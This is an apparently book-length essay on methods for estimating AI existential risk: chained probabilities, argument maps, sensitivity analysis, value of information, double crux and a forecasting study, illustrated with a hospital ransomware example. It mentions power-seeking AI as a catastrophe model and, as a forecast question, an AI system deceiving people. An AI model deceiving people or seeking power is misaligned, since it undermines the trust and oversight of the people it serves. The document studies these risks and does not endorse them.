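Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks long products of this kind are a trap, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 argument that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

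Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the later stages given that he had passed the earlier ones. A map would show Trump's real strength as a candidate as a shared cause of his passing each stage.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose Trump had a one-in-five chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and was otherwise a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.4. His average chance of passing any single stage is then 0.5, the figure Silver used. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%. If he passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two rises to 72%.

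An analyst may also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be his sixth stage. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the answer whatever the subject. If someone never goes above 0.8 for any step, the most they can give a ten-step argument is about 0.11. The hospital's analysts could make this mistake by accident if they split step C into finding the backups, getting the password and deleting every copy. Guessing 0.7 for each would cut step C from 0.5 to 0.34 without any new evidence. A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to keep splitting. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

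Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. He thinks survival requires many things to go right, so we should multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival rather than the steps to catastrophe. Yet his own estimate multiplies three steps towards catastrophe, at 85%, 95% and 95%, to get about 77%. Multiplying steps therefore doesn't have to give a low answer if the probabilities are high.

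Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, that he saw no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He concedes that it is really hard to update fully on imagined events. But he points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of potential customers will buy by multiplying the shares that pass each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall figure. The comparison is less reassuring for AI risk, because a business can count how many past customers got through each step, while nobody has a record of past AI takeovers.

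Avoiding multiplication can also lead to errors. Carlsmith notes that compressing an argument into a few premises, or guessing at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. van Gelder (2016), in *The Multi Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem*, discusses the opposite error, failing to multiply at all when faced with a chain of independent events. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes to an outcome can push an estimate too high. If twenty independent routes to a disaster are each given a probability of 0.05, the total probability is 0.64. If the true figure for each route is 0.02, the total is 0.33.

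The objection is a good reason to distrust the conditional probabilities in a long product, but the rule for multiplying them is a theorem. Estimating the same thing in more than one way is a sensible precaution. Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. He admits this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The hospital could get a better check by asking someone who has never seen its table to estimate the chance of a long halt directly.

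### Does mapping improve reasoning?

The best evidence on argument mapping comes from teaching. Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on it between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped passages from philosophy papers in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and received detailed feedback. On a logical reasoning test from the US law school entrance exam, they answered on average 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the seminar than at the start. A comparison group of 56 students improved by 0.5. The difference between the groups was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

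The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays on the same topics by 44 students from a lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored the seminar students 0.87 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.48.

These are large effects, but Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted to join and found no place. That group also started with slightly higher scores, and allowing for this reduces the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. More seriously, the comparison students had no intensive training of any kind in argument analysis, so the study can't separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of many hours of practice and feedback, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

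Some earlier studies of mapping found gains of a similar size. However, many had no comparison group, and most used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share identical or barely altered questions. When researchers gave students both that test and the law school questions, the gains on the law school questions were a third as large. The Princeton result is therefore encouraging but unusual. It also doesn't show that a risk analyst who draws a map will make a better estimate, because the students were reconstructing other people's arguments and made no forecasts.

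### Maps drawn by language models

Mapping arguments by hand takes a long time, but language models can now do much of it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used them to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately from summaries of what each guest had said, then GPT-4.1 compared their results with the source and settled on a final version. The September 2026 revision of the study covers 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each.

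For 76% of the conclusions, the argument needed at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated nearly all of their factual claims and forecasts, but left unstated about a third of their claims about cause and effect, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk, pair by pair, looking for "root" divergences, meaning disagreements that don't depend on any other disagreement between the two. On average, 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect and 26% were forecasts. Facts made up only 19%, about half their share of the premises. In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four of these depended on whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Someone with only a list of the seven might spend time on one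 that would disappear if the question about speed were settled.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing made up, and both accepted 196 without reservation. That is a good result for extraction, but the unstated premises still need care because the models supplied them by assuming that each speaker meant to argue coherently. The models may therefore have repaired arguments that had a hole. The guests on one podcast are also a narrow sample of the people who argue about AI, and the study didn't test whether any of the premises are true.

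### Weights and missing branches

The number of boxes on a map doesn't measure the strength of an argument. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47), but this difference doesn't show who is right. The thickness of a line records only how strong the person drawing it thought the evidence was. A Bayesian network requires a number instead of a line thickness, but the number may still be a guess. In the hospital's table, a 0.8 based on hundreds of past break-ins would look the same as a 0.8 that somebody made up, though a register of assumptions would distinguish them.

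A missing branch is harder to notice. A reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram pointed out that it covered accidents with AI but left out deliberate misuse. It also had no box for whether AI researchers will be cautious without outside pressure. Cottier and Shah had said that their diagram was selective, and some selection is unavoidable. When another reader suggested redirecting an arrow, the reply was that the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". But someone who sees only the finished diagram can't tell whether its makers rejected a missing branch or never thought of it.

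One remedy is for two people to draw their maps separately and then exchange them. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that each person put their own probabilities on the other's map, including on boxes they had never considered. The exchange can also show that they divide the world differently. One person may have a single box for "institutional competence" where the other has a separate box for how well the government would handle each crisis. They may then give different answers even though they agree about every particular government.

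The hospital's map is also missing a branch, the attack on its records supplier. Adding that route to the original 0.06 gave 0.107. If the two routes are independent, adding it to the corrected 0.078 gives 1 − 0.922 × 0.95, or about 0.124, which strengthens the case for the second site.

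## Measuring how far the conclusion depends on each assumption

The effect of each assumption is easiest to see in the hospital's original four-step table, before the map's shared causes and extra route raised the estimate. There, the chance of a long halt is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%, and the hospital buys a second recovery site only if the chance exceeds 10%. The analysts can change one number, or several at once, and see how much the result changes. They can also estimate how much they would learn by answering a question, which depends on how likely each answer is.

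### Swings and thresholds

In a pure product, a 1% change in any factor changes the result by 1%. Raising step C from 0.5 to 0.505 lifts the hospital's result from 6% to 6.06%, and so does raising step D from 0.6 to 0.606. A step's place in the chain therefore doesn't affect how sensitive the result is to it. The cruxes are the most uncertain steps, so the analysts need a lowest and a highest plausible value for each step.

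The range for step D is narrow because they have good records of how long other hospitals took to recover. For step C, reaching the backups, the range is very wide, from perhaps 0.05 if the network manager is right about the separate password to 0.9 if the outside tester is right.

| Step | Plausible range | Chance of a long halt | Swing | Value at which the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the group targets the hospital | 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.6% to 8.4% | 4.8 points | 0.83 |
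| B: it gets into the network | 0.2 to 0.6 | 3% to 9% | 6 points | 0.67 |
| C: it reaches the backups | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.6% to 10.8% | 10.2 points | 0.83 |
| D: recovery takes over a week | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5% to 7% | 2 points | 1.00 |

An assumption's swing is how much the final estimate changes when that assumption goes from its lowest to its highest plausible value while the others stay fixed. Step C has the largest swing and is the only step that can move the estimate past 10% by itself.

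The last column is a threshold analysis, in which the analysts divide 10% by the product of the other three steps. For step C that is 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 0.83. Step A has the same threshold, but nobody thinks an attack on this hospital is that likely. Thresholds are useful when people can't agree on ranges, because "could it be as high as 0.83?" is easier to answer than "what is the highest it could be?"

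A swing is only as reliable as the range used to calculate it. If the analysts had let step A go up to 0.9, it would also have reached 10.8%, and they would have had two cruxes. The ranges should at least mean the same thing for every step, such as an interval that the analysts think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Otherwise a cautious colleague who gives wide ranges will seem to have found more cruxes than a confident one.

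The 1% rule also fails when there is a second route to the harm. Including the attack on the records supplier brings the total risk to 10.7%. A 1% rise in step C then raises that total by only about 0.5%, because nearly half of the risk does not pass through step C.

### Assumptions that matter together

Raising only step A or only step B to its highest value leaves the chance below 10%. But if both are at their highest, the chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6%, and the hospital should buy. Testing one assumption at a time can't reveal this, because it holds every other assumption at its middle value. An analyst who did only that would wrongly report that the decision changes only if the tester is right about the password.

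With four steps, the analysts can try all sixteen combinations of lowest and highest values. The results range from 0.15% to 26.5%. Three exceed 10%, and all three have steps B and C at their highest values.

The combinations also show that the analysts should check the password before they look at recovery records. If step C is 0.05, the chance stays below 1.5% even with everything else at its highest, so learning more about the other steps would not change the conclusion. If step C is 0.9, the chance is 10.8%, and lowering step D from 0.6 to 0.55 brings it down to 9.9%. Recovery time was not a crux in the original table, but it becomes one if the tester is right.

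Global sensitivity analysis extends this idea from the extremes of each range to the whole range. A computer draws a value for every assumption at once, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This shows how often the conclusion changes and how much each assumption contributes to the spread of results. Suppose that every value within the hospital's ranges is equally likely and that the four steps vary independently. The chance of a long halt then exceeds 10% in about 14% of the draws. Step C alone accounts for 58% of the variance, the usual measure of spread, compared with 18% for step B, 12% for step A and 2% for step D. The remaining 10% comes from the steps acting in combination, which testing one step at a time would miss.

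If the hospital had to decide without learning anything more, it should compare the average over all the draws, 5.7%, with 10%. The 14% is a reason to look for more information before deciding, but not a reason to buy the site.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the steps vary independently. Cheaper and more capable AI agents would probably let criminals attack more hospitals and break into a larger share of those they attacked, so steps A and B could easily both be high. More of the draws would then exceed 10%, and the average would rise. Jackson and colleagues' complaint about risk models that treat their parameters as independent therefore applies to the ranges as much as to the central estimates.

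### How much an answer is expected to change an estimate

A swing doesn't depend on how likely each value is. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that does. The researchers work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They wanted to find the questions about the next few decades whose answers would be most informative about their "ultimate question", whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

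The value of information (VOI) of a nearer question is how much a person expects learning its answer to change their estimate of the ultimate question. Let U be the ultimate event and c a "yes" to the nearer question. The person estimates P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). These determine P(U | not c), because the estimates after a "yes" and a "no", weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to P(U).

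McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of each change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the divergence when someone moves from an old estimate q to a new estimate p is

K(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the estimate doesn't move, and it grows as p gets further from q. It also has a practical meaning. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to whatever happened. If p is the right estimate, K is the average score that the forecaster loses by sticking with q.

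VOI is the average of the two changes, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × K(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × K(P(U | not c), P(U)).

No question can be more informative than the ultimate question itself. Learning its answer would take the estimate to 0% or 100%, and the VOI of that is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the person is to begin with:

maximum VOI = −[q × ln q + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)], with q = P(U).

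Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives its "percent of maximum", which doesn't depend on the kind of logarithm.

Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, give an illustration. Someone puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. A nearer question has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would be good news and lower the estimate to 6.2%. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The calculation goes like this:

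1. After a "yes", K = 0.062 × ln(0.062 / 0.25) + 0.938 × ln(0.938 / 0.75) = 0.123.
2. After a "no", K = 0.297 × ln(0.297 / 0.25) + 0.703 × ln(0.703 / 0.75) = 0.0057.
3. VOI = 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029.
4. The maximum for an estimate of 25% is 0.562.
5. The question therefore scores 0.029 / 0.562, or about 5% of the maximum.

A "yes" is less likely than a "no", but it accounts for more than four fifths of the value of information because a "no" barely changes the estimate.

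The second illustration is a sceptic who starts at 1% and whose question also has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. The question's VOI is only 0.0053, less than a fifth of the first person's. But someone at 1% has much less uncertainty to resolve, so the maximum VOI is 0.056 and the question scores about 9.5% of it. That is almost twice the first person's percentage, so the two measures rank the questions in opposite orders.

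The maximum is low for confident people because P(c) × P(U | c) can't be greater than P(U). In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a man who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises it to 0.1%. They checked each survey answer against this limit and asked people to revise the answers that broke it.

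Percent of maximum is the share of a person's uncertainty that the question would remove on average. A single answer can still leave the person more uncertain than before, as in the first illustration, where a "no" moves the estimate from 25% towards 50%. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* equates the divergence with the fall in entropy after a "yes", but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

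Good questions score only about 5%. Jhrosenberg and colleagues studied 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. For at least half of the people on each side, some question was 5–10% as informative as being told the outcome by an oracle. In the *Conditional Trees* survey, the best question averaged 6.3% among eight superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer events. However, one person can easily shift an average over eight people. McCaslin and colleagues note that another question scored highly partly because of one person's strong opinion, and that for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing.

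The hospital's password question scores higher. For the hospital's 6% to be the weighted average of 10.8% and 0.6%, the analysts must think there is about a 53% chance that the tester is right. The question then scores 13% of the maximum. It concerns one of only four steps in the coming year, so it is more informative than a question about 2030 can be about 2100.

You can't simply add the scores of several questions, because two answers may give people the same information, or each may mean little without the other. To check for this, McCaslin and colleagues took four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of "yes" and "no", and the probability of extinction if that combination happened. This is laborious, and ten questions would have 1,024 combinations. Jhrosenberg and colleagues didn't collect such estimates,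 and they list the correlations between their questions as an open problem. For example, someone who learned in 2030 that AI systems could write and deploy other AI systems would probably also have learned that they had other dangerous abilities, so the second discovery would be less of a surprise than its separate score implies.

### Red flags

A red flag is an event that would greatly raise someone's estimate of a danger if it happened, however unlikely the event is, and a green flag is one that would greatly lower that estimate. Red flags usually have a low value of information (VOI) because they are usually unlikely, and VOI multiplies the size of each change by its probability.

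Suppose the person who starts at 25% considers an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 90%. That change has K = 0.95, nearly eight times the largest K in the earlier illustration. Multiplying by the probability of 0.001 leaves 0.00095, and the near-certain "no" adds almost nothing because it lowers the estimate only from 25% to 24.9%. The question scores 0.17% of the maximum, about one-thirtieth of the earlier question's score.

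The superforecasters' answers in *Conditional Trees* show something similar. On average, a "warning shot" in which an AI system deceived people would have multiplied their estimates of the probability of extinction by 3.2. It still ranked below two questions with smaller effects, one about revenue from deep learning (2.5) and one about whether extinction-level pathogens were feasible (1.9). The most likely reason is that they thought the deception less probable, although averaging over so few people can also reorder a list. An event with a big effect can still score well if people think it likely enough. For example, the question with the 6.3% score, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, would have multiplied their estimates by 23.

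An event with a low VOI can still matter if it happens. For example, the hospital's administrator password might turn up for sale on a criminal website. The chance of that in any one week is tiny, so the analysts expect to learn almost nothing by looking. But looking takes only a few minutes, and if they found the password, they would have to change it the same day. Analysts should therefore keep a list of such red flags to watch for and spend their research budget on questions with a high VOI.

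### Information that could change a decision

Decision analysts use "value of information" to mean the expected improvement in a decision, so a fact that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense, however much it changes anyone's beliefs. Vose Software's risk analysis reference page *Value-of-information* adds that the delay in getting the information sometimes has to be weighed against its value.

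*Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of rain is 30%, carrying an umbrella costs $5 in inconvenience whatever the weather, and being caught in the rain without one costs $50. Without a forecast, carrying the umbrella costs $5 and leaving it at home costs an average of 0.3 × $50 = $15, so it is better to carry it. With a perfect forecast, you would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of 0.3 × $5 = $1.50. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $5 − $1.50 = $3.50.

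Real forecasts are imperfect. Suppose one predicts rain on 90% of wet days and dry weather on 80% of dry days. It then predicts rain 41% of the time, and you take the umbrella at a cost of $5. When it predicts dry weather, the chance of rain is about 5%, so you leave the umbrella at home, at an average cost of about $2.50. The overall average cost is $3.55, so the forecast is worth $1.45.

As Doss-Gollin points out, forecasts are worth most when the two choices are nearly equal, and very little when one is obviously better. Decision analysis differs most from the Forecasting Research Institute's measure on this point. Suppose a long halt would cost the hospital $10 million and a second site would certainly prevent it. A site that cost $1 million a year would be worth buying if the chance of a long halt exceeded 10%, the threshold the hospital has been using. The table shows how much the hospital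 should pay for a reliable check of the password at three prices for the site.

| Price of the second site | Threshold | Percent of maximum VOI | Value of the check to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 6% | 13% | $254,000 |
| $1 million | 10% | 13% | $42,000 |
| $1.1 million | 11% | 13% | $0 |

At a price of $1 million, the hospital would buy the site only if the tester turned out to be right. Buying would then save $80,000, the difference between an expected loss of $1.08 million and the price. The tester has a 53% chance of being right, so the check is worth about $42,000. At $1.1 million, the hospital wouldn't buy even if the tester were right, so the check is worth nothing. The check is worth most at $600,000, because the hospital is then undecided between buying and not buying. It changes the analysts' beliefs by the same amount at all three prices.

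An imperfect check can also be worthless. Suppose the hospital's check is right 90% of the time and the site costs $1 million. If the result supports the tester, the chance that the tester is right rises from 53% to 91%, and the chance of a long halt rises from 6% to 9.9%. Despite this large change in belief, the hospital still wouldn't buy the site, so it shouldn't pay for the check. A check that is right 95% of the time could change its decision.

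Interactions between steps also affect what information is worth. Suppose steps A and B are each equally likely to be at the low or the high end of their ranges. Learning about either one alone is worth nothing, because neither can raise the chance above 10% while the other stays at its average, so an analyst who valued the two questions separately would drop both. But learning about both is worth $65,000, because there is a one-in-four chance that both are high, in which case the hospital would save $260,000 by buying.

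For a hospital with a price and a threshold, the decision analysts' measure is the better guide. That measure is harder to use for human extinction by 2100, because nobody faces a single choice about it with agreed costs. An estimate of that risk informs many people's decisions, and VOI is a reasonable way to compare questions when nobody can list those decisions. But a question that scores well on VOI may still be useless to a particular official, who should ask which answer would change the policy.

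### When ignorance dominates

All of these methods start from probabilities, which sometimes have very little evidence behind them. A result of 5.2% of the maximum looks precise even if someone made up the inputs, 6.2% and 29.7%, in under a minute. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the policy research centre CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), argues that probability is often the wrong tool when there is so little evidence.

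Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Suppose we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides we have seen have a star, so one in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But we have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the strength of the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are definitely blank, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides we haven't seen. If we had seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number.

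To apply this to a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% among certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 25% could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe, 75% certain of no catastrophe, and 0% ignorant. It could also come from one whose figures are 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether the estimate is well supported or has almost no support.

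This is a good criticism of single estimates, but it is weaker against VOI, which also uses people's estimates of how they would respond to new facts. If the second expert is consistent, almost any solid evidence should move that 25% a long way, whereas the first expert has little left to learn. Their conditional estimates should therefore differ even though their present ones agree. However, VOI can't measure ignorance that nobody has turned into a question.

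Belief and Plausibility have their own serious problem, because they depend heavily on how the analyst combines the experts' judgments. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the experts assign their remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and its Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. Their agreement on catastrophe is then 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, and the other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule, one standard choice, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which makes both Belief and Plausibility 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard choice, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

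The same two starting figures have therefore produced Beliefs from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and accepts that asking experts for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". Analysts have also had much more practice at estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility. The most useful part of the proposal is a suggestion that needs no combination rule: anyone who asks an expert for the probability of an event should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

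How far the criticism applies depends on the subject. Lohn considers probability often appropriate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to collect statistics on, but inappropriate for existential risk from AI, which has no record of past events. The hospital can use statistics for most of its argument, because it can find out how often hospitals are attacked and how long they take to recover. Only step C rests on ignorance, because the password either opens the backups or doesn't, and nobody has checked.

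For step C, a range is more accurate than a single figure. "Between 0.6% and 10.8%, depending mainly on one password" is more informative than "6%", which will be wrong whoever is right about the password. If the whole range were below 10%, the directors could decline the site without arguing about the exact number. Because the range includes that threshold, they have a reason to check the password, but they don't know what to do if they can't. If the site's seller wanted a decision that afternoon, the directors would still have to estimate the probability that the tester is right.

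## Finding the crux between people who disagree

The hospital's network manager opposes the second recovery site, and the outside tester wants the hospital to buy it. Each could work out which assumption matters most to their own estimate, but that assumption may not be the source of their disagreement. Double crux is a technique for finding a claim that would settle the matter for both. In 2023, forecasters and AI researchers spent two months looking for such claims about AI risk, but their views ended almost as far apart as they began.

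### The double crux procedure

Call the disputed conclusion A. Here it is "the hospital can do without a second site". CFAR defines a double crux as another claim, B, on which the two people also disagree and which meets two conditions:

- If B, then A.
- If not B, then not A.

For the hospital, B could be "the backups need a separate password". The manager believes A and B, and has to be willing to give up A if B is false. The tester rejects both, and has to be willing to accept A if B is true.

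CFAR's procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. The two people may hold opposite views, or one may be 60% sure of something and the other 90% sure.
2. Make it concrete. They define their terms, pick a specific test case, and talk about actions where they can.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists.
4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines B turning out true and then false, and asks whether they would really change their mind.
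5. Repeat, treating B as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

The second step can end an argument by itself. In *Double Crux*, Sabien retells the story of Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent discovered that they meant chances ranging from 20% to 80%.

Suppose the manager and the tester try the procedure. They agree to discuss whether the hospital should sign the seller's contract this month, rather than whether it "takes ransomware seriously". The tester starts by saying that criminals are attacking more hospitals every year. The manager says this wouldn't change the decision, because even if an attack were certain, the intruder would hardly ever reach the backups. (With step A at 1 and step C at 0.05, the chance of a long halt is only 1.2%.) The manager then asks what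 would make the tester drop the idea. The tester would drop it immediately if the backups needed a separate password, and the manager replies that if they didn't, the manager would sign the contract.

They then imagine each answer. The tester would still be uneasy if there were a separate password, because the staff might keep it in a file that any administrator can open. So they reword B as "someone with only an ordinary administrator's account can't get into the backups". Both still find this decisive, and they ask a technician to try it.

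Sabien counts the conversation as a success once both people accept the same two if-then statements, whatever the technician finds and even if they still disagree about the password. The technique also saves effort, because in an ordinary argument people guess at their opponent's reasons and hide their own, which they know best. It requires some goodwill, and someone who is already angry may take a request for their underlying reasons as a trap. Sabien concedes that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

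### How often a double crux exists

Critics think few disagreements between thoughtful people look like the one about the password. Someone's view on whether God exists, or on whether a research institute does good work, usually rests on many considerations, so losing any one weakens the view without overturning it. A single claim therefore rarely decides one person's view, and even more rarely decides two people's views in opposite directions.

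Comparing probabilities is one way to check a proposed crux, because "if not B, then not A" means that A can't be more probable than B. If the manager is 95% sure that the hospital can do without the site but only 70% sure about the password, then the password isn't the manager's crux. Some other reason must support the conclusion in at least some of the 30% of cases where the password claim is false. One critic offered to bet that more than a quarter of the "cruxes" named by people who know the technique would fail this test.

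A question can also be a crux for one person and not the other. The same critic had bet money with a colleague on whether an institute was doing good research. He expected losing to change his own opinion of the institute, but thought his colleague could lose and reasonably keep his opinion. Many considerations also affect how strongly people hold a view without reversing it. Someone who is 51% sure that God doesn't exist is much closer to someone who is 49% sure than to someone who is 99% sure, yet the person at 49% counts as being on the other side. This objection is weaker when a decision has a threshold. For the hospital, the difference between 9% and 11% matters more than the difference between 11% and 40%.

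Finding a crux may be a sign of bad reasoning. Experts usually know the argument an amateur finds decisive, and many still disagree with the amateur. If two amateurs agree that everything depends on one point, they may both be giving it too much weight. They may also search their own beliefs for an answer they could look up. A reader of Sabien's account compares one such discussion to people who know no medicine trying to decide whether a surgeon is cutting correctly.

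The critics' alternative comes from watching good philosophers argue. Each person gives the considerations that most affect their own view. They rank these by how much each might shift someone's view, discuss the most promising, and move to the next when progress slows. They don't need to find a claim that would settle the disagreement, or one that is equally important to both.

People who teach the double crux accept much of this, including the asymmetry. They say that one person's crux is useful even if the other doesn't share it, and that where no claim is decisive, people can discuss the one that would change their views most. The critics reply that this is just looking for key considerations under a new name. The teachers' better reply is that many reasons can depend on one unnoticed assumption. For example, the manager may have ten reasons to trust the backups, such as good audits and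 a reputable supplier, all of which assume that an intruder can't log in.

The teachers asked 124 workshop participants to pair off, find a disagreement and try the technique for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux, far more than the critics would expect. But participants judged this themselves just after the lesson, and nobody checked whether their cruxes met the two conditions. Those who reported finding one rated the conversation 8.1 out of 10 for value, and those who didn't rated it 7.6, so most of the reported benefit didn't depend on finding one.

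The technique probably works best when two people with similar goals have to decide what to do, as in the hospital example. It is much harder to apply to disagreements about the long-term risk from AI.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Jhrosenberg and colleagues summarised this study of 22 people in 2024, and Rosenberg and Karger published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

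In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't argued for long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best case for concern.

For the new study, the researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the chance of extinction below 1%. They also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly through recommendations from the effective altruism community and from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs for video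 calls in which each had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the recent release of GPT-4.

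Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030. They might agree about 2030 but expect different things later. Or they might have different worldviews that affect far more than their opinions about AI.

The study provides moderate evidence against the first explanation. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. For example, both sides said that the sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Still, three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Someone can also summarise an argument accurately without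 seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Whether an answer would bring two people closer

To test the second explanation, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of the best into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and made more careful forecasts on four questions. They estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes".

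Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues also use the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, because the answer is expected to bring the two people closer together, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

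Whether the ordinary password opens the hospital's backups is a perfect convergent crux. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that it does, and the tester thinks there is a 95% chance. Their estimates of the chance of a long halt are then 1.1% and 10.3%. But both accept that this chance is 10.8% if the password opens the backups and 0.6% if it doesn't, so they will agree completely once the technician reports whether it does.

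For less tidy cases, the researchers measure disagreement with the same divergence K that they use for VOI. They ask what each person would gain, in the logarithmic score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, this gives

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

The value of discrimination is then

VOD = D now − [P(c) × D after a "yes" + P(not c) × D after a "no"].

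The two people usually disagree about P(c) too, so the researchers combine the two estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen.
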